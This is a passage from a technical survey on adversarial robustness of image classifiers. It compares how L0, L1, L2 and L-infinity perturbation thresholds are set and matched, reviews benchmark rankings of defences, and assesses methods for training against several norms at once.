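Any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the threshold reaches half the distance between classes, rather than the full distance, as Risse and colleagues conclude. At half the distance, the picture midway between the two closest differently labelled pictures is within the threshold of both, so whatever label the model gives it, it fails on at least one of them. Half the distance is about 34 levels for CIFAR-10, far above the customary threshold of 8, but only about 9 for the traffic signs. At first the conflict affects only the closest pair, so it lowers the best possible score very slightly.

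These distances greatly overestimate how large a threshold can be before the true label changes. The labelling study found changed digits on MNIST at a threshold of 0.3, which looks safe by this measure and which Risse and colleagues call reasonable. This happens because an attacker only has to make an image that people read as another digit, which doesn't require reproducing another picture from the data set.

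A suitable threshold also depends on picture size. Tiny ImageNet pictures have four times as many colour values as CIFAR-10 pictures, and the smallest distance between classes is 2.8 times as large under L1 and 1.5 times as large under L2, but the same under L-infinity. An L1 or L2 threshold that suits small pictures may therefore be very strict or very lenient for pictures of other sizes. L0 thresholds have the same problem, since ten pixels are 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.02% of a 224 by 224 picture.

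L0 and L-infinity also reach the limits of visibility and recognition in different ways. Under L0 a pixel may take any colour, so even a threshold of one pixel allows a bright red dot in a blue sky, which is easy to see but leaves the picture recognisable as sky. Changing fewer pixels doesn't always make the change less visible. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that another attack altered fewer pixels than its own, but that those changes were easier to see because of where they were.

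Under L0, changing the correct answer requires altering enough pixels to cover or redraw the important parts of the object. On MNIST this took about 26 pixels, or 3% of the image, because a single pen stroke can distinguish one digit from another. The combined test changes at most ten pixels, which seems unlikely to alter most CIFAR-10 objects, though it could erase a distant bird. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that small L2 perturbations can hide small objects. The detection studies described above all used L-infinity, so this judgement about L0 on photographs is based more on reasoning than on measurements.

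Under L-infinity, the attacker may change every value. A small threshold can make the change invisible, but a larger one lets the attacker reshade the whole object. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and one of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. Random noise of the same size would not do this. The highest level of the combined test, 10/255, is below both figures but above the 8/255 at which Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images. Most failures of the ordinary networks in the 2019 test were probably real errors, but an evaluator shouldn't assume the same for today's most robust models.

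### When a visible change is still a fair test

Eddoubi and colleagues use thresholds of 16/255 and 32/255 even though the distortion is considerable. They treat the perturbations as a bounded worst case, not as invisible changes. This is a good justification if the pictures keep their true labels and the attacker has no need to hide. For example, an obviously damaged picture can fool an automatic filter that nobody supervises. Jacobsen and colleagues still call robustness within a norm a useful benchmark task, despite the failures they found.

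The defence is weaker if a person checks the pictures. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations are then the greater danger, because an operator could spot most of the large ones. Their results show that the choice of threshold affects which model an evaluator would choose. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with their method, which leaves the important parts of each training picture unaltered, had a robust accuracy of 81.3% at 1/255, against 80.1% for standard adversarial training. At 8/255, their method had 36.5%, against 45.5% for standard adversarial training. They have an interest in the argument, since their method does best at the thresholds they consider most important.

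An evaluator learns more when a model passes at a high threshold than when it fails. A model that withstands every perturbation up to 8/255 on an image also withstands the invisible ones. If it fails at 8/255, the evaluator still has to test smaller thresholds to find out whether a change nobody would notice is enough to fool it.

Only people can check whether the true label still applies. With a sample of 100 pictures, as in the combined test, someone could look at every successful attack in an afternoon and set aside the pictures that no longer show the original object. This wouldn't uncover invariance-based failures, because the test records them as correct answers. To find those, an evaluator has to make pictures whose true class changes within the threshold and ask people to label them.

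## When are an L0 threshold and an L-infinity threshold equally strict?

Kotyan and Vargas use the same four numbers as thresholds for pixels and for colour levels, but equal numbers don't make the thresholds equally strict. In a file with 16-bit colour, the limit of ten levels would become about 2,570, while the limit of ten pixels would stay the same. Researchers who use several norms normally set a separate threshold for each. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the symbol ε for all of them, but states that its value typically differs between norms.

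To claim that a model is weaker under L0 than under L-infinity, we therefore need a rule that pairs a number of pixels with a number of levels. Several such rules exist, and they give very different answers.

### Matching by size in a third norm

The simplest rule treats two limits as equal if the largest perturbations they allow have the same size in some other norm. Take a picture with N pixels and therefore 3N colour values. A limit of t levels lets the attacker move all 3N values by t. A limit of k pixels lets the attacker move 3k values by up to 255. The largest Lp sizes are

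t × (3N)^(1/p) and 255 × (3k)^(1/p)

and they are equal when

k = N × (t/255)^p

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so an L-infinity threshold of 8 levels corresponds to an L0 threshold of 1,024 × (8/255)² ≈ 1 pixel by L2 (p = 2) and 1,024 × 8/255 ≈ 32 pixels by L1 (p = 1).

| L-infinity limit | Picture size | Equal pixels by L2 | Equal pixels by L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 32 × 32 | 0.016 | 4 |
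| 3 levels | 32 × 32 | 0.14 | 12 |
| 5 levels | 32 × 32 | 0.39 | 20 |
| 8 levels | 32 × 32 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 10 levels | 32 × 32 | 1.6 | 40 |
| 4 levels | 224 × 224 | 12 | 787 |

Measured by L2, the L0 half of the combined test allows larger perturbations than the L-infinity half at all four robustness levels, but measured by L1, the L-infinity half always allows larger ones, by a factor of four. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of ten pixels and a threshold of ten intensity levels are equally strict under an Lp norm with p of about 1.43. For one pixel and one intensity level, p is about 1.25.

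The equivalent L0 threshold also grows in proportion to the number of pixels in the picture. When matched by L2 norm, an L-infinity threshold of four levels is equivalent to an L0 threshold of 12 pixels at 224 by 224, but only a quarter of a pixel on CIFAR-10. A tester who kept the threshold pairs 1, 3, 5 and 10 for larger pictures would make the L0 half of the test much easier to pass relative to the L-infinity half.

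How L0 and L-infinity thresholds are matched changes what the published results mean. Kotyan and Vargas write that the adversarially trained ResNet is easier to attack by changing a few pixels (L0) than under an L-infinity threshold, and that the opposite is true for CapsNet. The table compares their attack success rates under three pairings of thresholds. Where a threshold falls between two that they tested, the table gives the rates for both.

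| Pairing | Adversarially trained ResNet, L0 / L-infinity | CapsNet, L0 / L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Same number: 10 pixels and 10 levels | 86% / 57% | 57% / 97% |
| Equal by L2: 1.6 pixels and 10 levels | 22–52% / 57% | 21–37% / 97% |
| Equal by L1: 10 pixels and 2.5 levels | 86% / 3–12% | 57% / 13–34% |

Both models are weaker under L-infinity if strictness is measured by L2, but weaker under L0 if it is measured by L1. Comparisons within one norm still show a real difference between the models, since the attack succeeds more often on the ResNet at an L0 threshold of ten pixels and more often on CapsNet at an L-infinity threshold of ten levels.

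### Does the Threshold Attack need only 12% of the perturbation?

Kotyan and Vargas state in their abstract and conclusions that the Threshold Attack needs only about 12% of the One-Pixel Attack's perturbation to achieve similar results, but their measurements give a ratio between 20% and 23% on each of the seven networks. Across these networks, the mean L2 size is between 39.1 and 39.3 for the Threshold Attack at a threshold of one level, and between 172 and 192 for the One-Pixel Attack.

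The 12% is probably the ratio of the two attacks' largest possible L2 sizes. Moving all 3,072 values by one level gives √3072 ≈ 55.4, and moving one pixel from black to white gives 255 × √3 ≈ 441.7, so the first is 12.5% of the second. The paper gives the one-pixel maximum as 765, but that is its L1 size. In practice, the one-pixel attack used about 40% of its maximum and the Threshold Attack about 70%.

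The order reverses under L1, where the Threshold Attack changed the picture on average at least 4.6 times as much as the one-pixel attack on every network. If no value changes by more than one level, each absolute change is at least as large as its square, so the L1 size is at least the square of the L2 size. A mean L2 size of 39.2 therefore implies a mean L1 size of at least about 1,540, twice the maximum of 765 for a one-pixel change. The actual one-pixel changes were smaller than that maximum. A change to three colour values has an L1 size of at most √3 times its L2 size, so their L1 averages were at most 298 to 332, depending on the network.

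"Similar results" also overstates the agreement between the two attacks. Their average success rates over the seven networks are nearly equal, at 30% for one pixel and 31% for one level. But on DenseNet the rates are 20% for one pixel and 38% for one level, and on CapsNet they are 29% and 13%.

### What size matching leaves out

Matching thresholds by largest possible L2 size is biased against the L0 attacker. Any colour value can move by ten levels in at least one direction, but only a value of 0 or 255 can move by the full 255. A mid-grey pixel can move by about 128 levels in each colour, so its largest L2 size is 222 instead of 442. The formula assumes that every changed pixel moves by 255 levels in each colour, so it allows the L0 attacker too few pixels.

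A conversion based on measured perturbation sizes can't be used to compare models, because it changes with the model. At threshold 10, the mean L2 size of the Few-Pixel Attack's perturbations was 5.3 times that of the Threshold Attack's on ResNet, but only 1.9 times on CapsNet.

Commonly used thresholds don't follow the rule either. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) pairs an L-infinity threshold of 4/255 with an L2 threshold of 0.314 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 with 1.5 on MNIST. Those L-infinity thresholds allow perturbations with L2 sizes up to 0.87 and 8.4, which are 2.8 and 5.6 times the paired L2 thresholds.

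Perturbations of equal size can also have unequal effects. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli tried to sort 12 attacks into groups so that a tester could run one attack from each. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures on two networks in 222 configurations, and measured every result with the four norms and eight measures of image quality. They could group only a few attacks, which had very similar formulas, and they advise against using these groups to reduce the set of attacks.

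Two of their sample pictures show how norms can disagree about which change is larger. The change made by JSMA, an attack that picks out the most influential values, has an L2 size of 0.43 and an L1 size of 3.0. The other change, apparently made by an attack called HopSkipJump, has an L2 size of 0.21 and an L1 size of 8.3. The JSMA change is about twice as large by L2 but about a third as large by L1.

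### Sets that do not contain each other

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, ask less of their thresholds. They want a model with proven robustness to several norms at once, and they study the case in which no norm's requirement is redundant. If every perturbation allowed under one norm is also allowed under another, a guarantee for the larger set already covers the smaller one. With n colour values, neither the L1 set nor the L-infinity set contains the other when

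ε∞ < ε₁ < n × ε∞

The left side ensures that changing a single value by ε₁ breaks the L-infinity limit, and the right side ensures that changing every value by ε∞ breaks the L1 limit.

This allows any ε₁ from about 0.008 to 24 for their CIFAR-10 L-infinity threshold of 2/255. They chose 2, guided by thresholds in earlier papers and by a theorem on how much L2 robustness the other two guarantees imply.

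Their inequality doesn't cover L0, but the same reasoning applies. Changing one pixel by more than t levels breaks only the L-infinity limit, and changing every pixel by one level breaks only the L0 limit. Neither set therefore contains the other, whether the thresholds are ten pixels and ten levels, one pixel and ten levels, or 500 pixels and one level. This condition can show that neither half of the test is redundant, but it gives no reason to prefer one pair of thresholds over another.

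It also permits tests of very unequal difficulty. On an undefended MNIST network, Croce and Hein's attacks produced an error of 2.3% at their L1 threshold and 88.5% at their L-infinity threshold. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 61.0% and 88.6%. The gap on MNIST mostly reflects the choice of thresholds rather than special resistance to L1 attacks.

Croce and Hein added a more informative check by counting how many adversarial examples found under one norm also satisfied the other limit. For L1 and L-infinity, no examples did so in either direction on any of their four data sets. For L2 and L-infinity, every adversarial example from the L2 attack on MNIST also satisfied the L-infinity limit, even though each limit allows some perturbations that the other excludes.

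They also note that the L1 set has a far smaller volume than the L-infinity set and lies mostly inside it, yet the attacks found entirely different examples. Volume is therefore a poor guide to strictness, and it can't be used for L0 at all, because the set of ten-pixel changes has zero volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

### Equal damage to a reference model

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, match attacks by their effect on networks trained to resist them. Their reference is adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For an attack A and a size ε, ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy under that attack that a network of a fixed design achieves after adversarial training against A. The calibration has three steps:

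1. Train networks against the attack at a series of sizes, each double the last. Start where the attack barely lowers accuracy and stop where it ruins accuracy or confuses people.
2. Calculate the ATA at each size.
3. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of L-infinity at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels.

Three of the six matches for CIFAR-10 are below, with sizes in levels and ATA in per cent.

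| L-infinity size (ATA) | L2 size (ATA) | L1 size (ATA) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (81.6) | 160 (79.6) | 780 (83.2) |
| 8 (71.3) | 320 (67.3) | 1,560 (73.8) |
| 16 (46.5) | 640 (49.9) | 6,240 (47.4) |

The model under test then receives a score for each attack, which divides its accuracies at the six sizes by the reference accuracies:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations of 8 levels scored 82.6 for L-infinity and 72.0 for L2. It is weaker under L2 in that it falls further short of networks trained for L2 than of networks trained for L-infinity.

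Matching thresholds by damage gives very different results from matching them by size. An L-infinity threshold of eight levels allows an L1 size of up to 24,576, nearly sixteen times the L1 threshold of 1,560 that does about the same damage. The L2 thresholds are closer, at 443 when matched by size and 320 when matched by damage.

Kang and colleagues did not include an L0 attack, but their L1 results imply a rough lower limit on the matching number of pixels. Any two-pixel change has an L1 size of at most 1,530, so a two-pixel attack can do no more damage to a given network than an L1 attack limited to 1,560. That L1 attack is about as harmful as an L-infinity attack limited to 8 levels, so an L0 attack would need at least about two pixels to match it. For 4 levels on 224 by 224 pictures, the matching L1 size is 76,500, and the same argument gives at least about 100 pixels. These limits are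 higher than the answers from L2 size matching (1 and 12 pixels). A stronger L1 attack than the one used in 2019 would lower both limits.

The choice of reference matters even more. The combined test's own success rates can serve to match ten levels with a number of pixels:

- on the plain ResNet, about ten pixels (83% at ten levels, 85% at ten pixels)
- on the adversarially trained ResNet, between three and five pixels (57%, against 52% and 66%)
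- on CapsNet, more than 127 pixels (97%, against 88% at 127 pixels)

Pairing an L0 threshold of ten with an L-infinity threshold of ten is defensible if the reference is an undefended ResNet and the attacks are those of 2022. But an undefended network is a poor reference, because strong attacks bring its error close to 100% under both norms, which leaves no difference to calibrate against. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by using adversarially trained networks, with separate ones for each attack so that no norm is favoured. Their calibration still depends on how well that training works, because an attack that is hard to train against will look stronger than it is. They had difficulty training against the largest L1 and L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10.

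No single conversion rate between norms could suit every model. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses a toy problem that shows why. One classifier relies on a single value that is either +1 or −1. Moving that value by 1 defeats it, so the smallest change that defeats it has size 1 under both L1 and L-infinity. Another classifier adds up d values that each carry a little information. An attacker can defeat it by shifting all d values slightly, and the size of that change is d times as large under L1 as under L-infinity. These two ratios, 1 and d, are the ends of the range that Croce and Hein allow.

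Setting the thresholds to cause equal damage can also hide a weakness that most classifiers share. If nearly all image classifiers were easier to break with a few strong changes than with many faint ones, the calibration would lower the pixel limit until the difference disappeared. An evaluator could still use the test to find that a model is unusually weak under L0, but not that classifiers in general are.

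The range of perturbation sizes tested can bias a comparison between attacks. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately restricted their results to ranges that were mismatched in strength. This made L1 attacks and elastic attacks (which warp the image) look stronger than they did in the full results.

They drew only conclusions that hold however strength scales with size. For instance, networks trained against L2 did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks and better against every other type, at all the sizes for which L-infinity training helped. The claim that the adversarially trained ResNet is easier to attack with a few pixels does not meet this standard, because it reverses when the measure changes from L1 to L2.

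### Equal effect on people

An evaluator could also match the limits by asking people. Let V₀(k) be the share of people who notice a k-pixel attack and V∞(t) the share who notice an attack of t levels. The matching limit is the k for which

V₀(k) = V∞(t)

The evaluator could instead count the people who no longer give the original label, and the result might be very different. One bright pixel can be obvious without hiding the object, so matching by recognition would tend to produce a much larger pixel limit than matching by visibility.

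The visibility studies described earlier tested only L-infinity, so they can't supply V₀. For recognition, the MNIST study by Tramèr and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Changing about 26 pixels gave more digits a new label than a program's changes did within an L-infinity limit of 0.4, but fewer than a person's changes did within the same limit. Whether a 26-pixel limit is stricter than an L-infinity limit of 0.4 therefore depends on whether a program or a person makes the L-infinity changes. Matching by size would equate 0.4 with 125 pixels under L2 or 314 under L1, both far more than 26.

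A perceptual metric can replace human participants. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses one to compare different styles of attack, and combinations of them, on a single scale. To match an L0 threshold to a chosen L-infinity threshold, a tester would raise the number of pixels the L0 attacker may change until both attacks had the same average distortion. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but any distortion the metric underestimates will bias the match. For example, a metric that averages over the whole picture may give almost no weight to a single bright pixel that a person would spot at once, and would then allow the L0 attacker too many pixels.

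## Which models does each norm favour?

Adversarial training also uses a norm, and a model tends to do best when tested with the norm it was trained on. The adversarially trained ResNet that Kotyan and Vargas tested was trained on L-infinity attacks. Averaged over the four levels, this training lowered the Threshold Attack's success rate by 41.5 points compared with the plain ResNet, but raised the Few-Pixel Attack's by one point. This result comes from only one model, tested on 100 images.

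### Twenty defences under four norms

The July 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues is a much broader test. Of its 20 CIFAR-10 defences, numbered C1 to C20, twelve were trained on L-infinity attacks, four on L2, two on L0, one on L1, and one on L1, L2 and L-infinity together. Models are ranked by DOI, the area under a model's robustness curve as a percentage of the best area the pool allows.

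The table averages the DOI over the models in each training group. It leaves out C14, an L-infinity model that comes last under all four norms. The best possible area differs between norms, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Trained against | Models | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 11 | 34.0 | 27.1 | 56.5 | 77.0 |
| L2 | 4 | 42.8 | 53.7 | 72.6 | 49.1 |
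| L1 | 1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L0 | 2 | 64.5 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 1 | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The advantage is clearest under L-infinity, where the eleven models trained for that norm take the first eleven places. The weakest of them has a DOI of 62.5%, compared with 54.5% for the best of the other models. Under L1, the only model trained purely on L1 leads by almost 18 points. The pattern is less consistent under L2 and L0. The L1 model comes third under L2, ahead of two models trained on L2, and one of the two L0 models comes only fourth under L0.

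A model that ranks first under one norm can rank much lower under others. C6, trained on L-infinity, ranks first under L-infinity but 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. C16, trained on L0, ranks first under L0 but 18th under the other three. At the usual thresholds, AutoAttack reduces C16's robust accuracy to 7.4% under L2, 0.2% under L1 and zero under L-infinity.

The L1 failure is surprising, because L0 and L1 attacks can both concentrate their changes on a few values. On the 0-to-1 scale, any change to at most 12 colour values stays within the L1 threshold of 12. C16's training allowed changes to 120 entries, so C16 should resist most of these small changes. The L1 attacks presumably succeeded by spreading the same total change over many more values.

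Spearman's rank correlation between the L0 and L-infinity rankings is −0.36 for the 20 defences, compared with 0.79 for the seven undefended architectures of Kotyan and Vargas. The choice between these two norms can therefore matter far more when ranking defences than when ranking ordinary networks. The correlation is negative partly because the pool mixes models trained for different norms. Among the eleven L-infinity models in the table, it is about 0.22, so L-infinity rank is a weak predictor of L0 rank even when every model was trained for the same norm.

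### Does this L0 ranking count pixels?

The L0 results are probably based on the number of changed colour values rather than changed pixels. Scionis and colleagues don't say so outright, but they define perturbation size over all the entries of the input and describe a different L0 ensemble as "pixel-wise". Their main L0 attack, σ-zero, also minimises the number of changed values.

The two L0 defences come from the same paper as the pixel-wise ensemble, so their training probably counted pixels. If so, C16 came first under a different count from the one used to train it.

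Counting colour values instead of pixels could also help the L1 model, which ranks third under L0. In the Sparse-RS experiment described earlier, the L1-trained model's lead over the L2-trained one was much larger when the limit applied to colour values than when it applied to pixels. A ranking under the Few-Pixel Attack, which counts pixels, might therefore be rather different.

### The same method with a different norm

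The 20 defences also differ in network size, training data and method, so the group averages can't isolate the effect of the norm. C10 and C11 come closer to a controlled comparison. Both are ResNet-18 networks trained with the same method, C10 on L-infinity attacks and C11 on L2 attacks. C18 and C5 are a similar pair from a single software library. The table gives the L0 ranks of these four defences and their robust accuracies, in per cent, under AutoAttack.

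| Model | Trained against | Place under L0 | L1 at 12 | L2 at 0.5 | L-infinity at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C10 | L-infinity | 19th | 5.3 | 65.7 | 57.6 |
| C11 | L2 | 5th | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.1 |
| C18 | L-infinity | 18th | 4.7 | 59.3 | 51.0 |
| C5 | L2 | 14th | 26.2 | 70.3 | 29.6 |

In both pairs, the L-infinity model scores higher than the other model under L-infinity and lower under the other three norms. In the C10 and C11 pair, the model trained on L2 scores 13.5 points lower under L-infinity but 11.4 points higher under L2 and 37.8 points higher under L1.

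The training method still matters within a norm. The two L0 defences, C15 and C16, differ by 15 points of DOI under L0. C15 used ordinary adversarial training with PGD, while C16 used TRADES, which penalises differences between a model's predictions on a clean picture and on its attacked copy.

### ImageNet models that do well everywhere

All ten ImageNet defences in the benchmark were trained on L-infinity attacks, but three of them, I4, I9 and I10, rank in the top four under every norm. Across all ten, the rank correlation between L0 and L-infinity is 0.87. The training norm therefore doesn't fully determine which norms a model performs well under.

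Two L-infinity models with similar robustness to L-infinity attacks can differ widely under other norms. At 4/255, I1 and I2 have robust accuracies of 45.2% and 46.0% under AutoAttack. At the L1 threshold of 40, I1 keeps 8.6% and I2 keeps 36.0%. At the L2 threshold of 3.0, the figures are 6.5% and 27.5%.

Architecture may explain some of this. I2 is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. I4, I9 and I10 come from a paper that studied how architecture and training affect robustness to other norms. But the ten models differ in too many ways for the benchmark to identify the cause. A tester who knows only that a model was trained on L-infinity can predict that an L-infinity test will favour it, but not by how much.

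### Why robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

L-infinity training doesn't help under L1, and Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that for some data, no classifier can be robust under both norms. The toy problem from the previous section, in which one value carries a lot of information and many others carry a little, shows why.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The input's first value equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 2,500 values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1. Any one of them barely helps predict the label, but their sum has mean 100y and standard deviation 50, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

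An L-infinity attacker can move every value by up to 0.08, and an L1 attacker can make changes that add up to at most 2. The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers, one that reads only the strong value and one that uses only the sum.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 0.08 | L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak values | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

The L-infinity attacker can barely move the strong value, but can shift the sum by 2,500 × 0.08 = 200, which moves its centre from +100 to −100. The L1 attacker can change the strong value from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum by only 2.

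A cleverer classifier that combines both kinds of value can't escape. Take a picture with label +1 and let the L-infinity attacker shift all its weak values to imitate label −1. Then take a picture with label −1 and let the L1 attacker flip its strong value. The two results have exactly the same distribution, because in both the strong value points to +1 and the weak values point to −1. Any answer that is right for one picture is wrong for the other, and the same holds with the labels swapped. For every classifier, therefore,

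accuracy under L-infinity + accuracy under L1 ≤ 100%

and the share of pictures it gets right under both attacks can't exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The proof depends on thresholds large enough for each attacker to erase one kind of evidence completely. If the L-infinity attacker could move each value by only 0.02, the sum would still be centred on 50 after the attack, and the classifier that uses the sum would be right 84% of the time. That classifier would still be right 97.5% of the time under L1, so the conflict would mostly disappear.

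Photographs seem to be closer to this milder case. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter report that Tramèr and Boneh found L-infinity training interfering with L1 and L2 training on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and Singh (2024) report in *RAMP* that a ResNet-18 trained only on L-infinity had a robust accuracy of 47.4% at 8/255. Networks of the same size trained against several norms had between 40.7% and 46.0%, so covering the other norms lowered robust accuracy by an estimated 1.4 to 6.7 points.

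A network can also quickly lose robustness to the norm it was first trained on. Jiang and Singh took a network trained on L-infinity attacks and trained it on L1 attacks for one epoch, a single pass through the training images. It lost a large part of its L-infinity robustness.

### Training against several norms at once

A trainer who wants a model to resist several norms can extend the two-layer problem of adversarial training:

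min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over norms p of max over δ allowed under p of Loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner step now has to find the most damaging perturbation under any of the norms. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two simple ways to approach this. The AVG method attacks each picture once per norm and trains on all the perturbed pictures. The MAX method runs the same attacks but trains only on the perturbed picture with the highest loss. Both multiply the computation needed for the attacks by the number of norms.

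MSD (multi steepest descent), the method introduced in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combines the norms inside a single attack:

1. Start from the unaltered picture.
2. From the current perturbation, take one step for each norm in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pull the result back within that norm's threshold.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and discard the others.
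4. Repeat from the second step.

An L-infinity step changes every value by the same amount, while an L1 step puts the whole change on the value with the largest gradient. MAX runs a separate attack with each kind of step, but MSD can switch between them during a single attack.

SAT and E-AT each draw one norm at random each time. SAT draws from L1, L2 and L-infinity, while E-AT draws from only L1 and L-infinity. Both need only about as much compute as training against one norm, but they don't always train on the strongest attack.

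RAMP adds two ideas to MAX. For each training picture, it makes an L1 version and an L-infinity version. Where the model labels the L-infinity version correctly, RAMP penalises any difference between its class probabilities on the two versions, which discourages it from losing that correct answer as it learns to resist L1. The total loss is

L = L_max + λ × L_KL

where L_max is the loss on the more damaging version, L_KL is the penalty, and λ sets its weight.

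The other addition uses clean pictures to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. RAMP trains one copy of the model on clean pictures and another on attacked ones, then compares how the weights in each layer changed. It mixes part of the clean change into the update where the two changes point in broadly the same direction, and ignores the clean change where they conflict.

### What the methods achieve

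The usual measure for these methods is union accuracy, the share of images a model labels correctly under every attack type in the test. The table compares six methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, at thresholds of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. Jiang and Singh took the figures for the first five from earlier work. All figures are percentages measured under AutoAttack.

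| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

Every method has its lowest accuracy under L-infinity, so that norm largely determines the union accuracy. The three methods with the highest union accuracy achieved it by accepting lower robustness under other norms. From SAT to RAMP, accuracy rises 5.3 points under L-infinity but falls 5.7 points under L1 and 2.2 under L2.

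Progress since 2020 looks small in this comparison. The original MSD paper reported a union accuracy of 47.0%, 6.4 points above the simpler combinations of attacks, but here MSD and MAX are level. RAMP's lead over MAX is 0.6 points, about the same as the spread between repeated runs, and it disappears at λ = 2, the value Jiang and Singh chose for their main experiments. RAMP does take less compute to run than MAX.

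Larger networks do better. RAMP reached union accuracies of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet when it started from networks already trained on L-infinity. The ImageNet thresholds were 255 for L1, 2 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity. That L1 threshold is more than six times the AutoAttack reference value of 40, so the ImageNet result isn't comparable with the L1 scores of I1 and I2.

The thresholds also decide which norm limits union accuracy. With the L-infinity threshold lowered to 2/255, a RAMP model trained from scratch had a union accuracy of 59.1%, the same as its L1 accuracy. With L-infinity back at 8/255 and L2 raised from 0.5 to 1.5, union accuracy fell to 37.1%, close to the L2 accuracy of 37.2%. E-AT did much worse at these last thresholds, with a union accuracy of 25.5%, because it never trains on L2 attacks.

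*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added to RAMP a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% at the first of these two sets of thresholds and from 37.1% to 37.5% at the second. The paper gives no spread between runs, and the earlier RAMP results varied by about as much as these gains.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tried to avoid forcing one set of weights to serve every norm. They began with two networks, one trained on L1 and one on L-infinity, and joined their weights with a curve:

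weights(t) = (1 − t)² × θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) × ω + t² × θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, and t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only ω, which bends the curve, until the networks along it resist attacks under all three norms reasonably well. Networks near the L1 end were still most robust to L1 attacks, and those near the other end to L-infinity attacks. L2 robustness peaked in between, so the trade-off appeared along the whole curve.

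The finished model uses parts from several points on the curve as "experts", and a small component called a router chooses one expert for each input. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the model's union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD, at the thresholds in the six-method table. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with thresholds of 75, 2 and 4/255, it was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD. Zhang and Wang did not compare their method with RAMP.

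The paper's own stress test casts doubt on the CIFAR-100 result. It used an L-infinity attack that steers the router towards the L1 expert and makes that expert fail. Accuracy was 14.6% under this attack, compared with 19.7% under AutoAttack. If the 14.6% describes the whole model at the same threshold, the true union accuracy can't be higher, which puts it below MSD's reported score.

The choice of experts affected how severe this weakness was. When Zhang and Wang included more specialised experts on the ImageNet subset, L-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.0% to 47.5%, but accuracy under the targeted attack fell from 38.2% to 15.7%. A tester who ran only the standard attacks would have preferred the model that was less robust to the targeted attack.

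Training on several norms doesn't guarantee better results than training on a well-chosen one. In the 2026 benchmark, C9 trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity together, while C11 trained only on L2. At the customary thresholds, C11 leads C9 under all three norms, with 43.1% to 41.3% for L1, 77.1% to 58.9% for L2 and 44.1% to 35.5% for L-infinity. C11 uses a later training method, so this doesn't show that L2 training is better in principle. C9 leads under L0, with a DOI of 64.6% to C11's 50.1%.

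None of these multi-norm methods trains on L0 attacks, and the evidence on whether they help against them is mixed. C9 ranks second of 20 under L0. But in a separate test by Jiang and Singh with larger CIFAR-10 networks, RAMP kept 55.5% accuracy under an L0 attack, the same as a model trained only on L-infinity, while a model trained only on L1 kept 79.0%. The L0 attack was probably weak, because a network designed to withstand ordinary image corruption kept 74.1% under it but scored zero under another of the attacks.

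## Can L0 and L-infinity tests stand in for L1 and L2?

Most methods for training against several norms use L1 or L2 attacks. The combined test omits both norms because Kotyan and Vargas argue that they allow perturbations that make a picture unrecognisable. Even if that argument fails, the test might not need L1 and L2, as long as a model that resists both a few strong changes and many faint ones also resists everything in between.

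### The argument against L1 and L2

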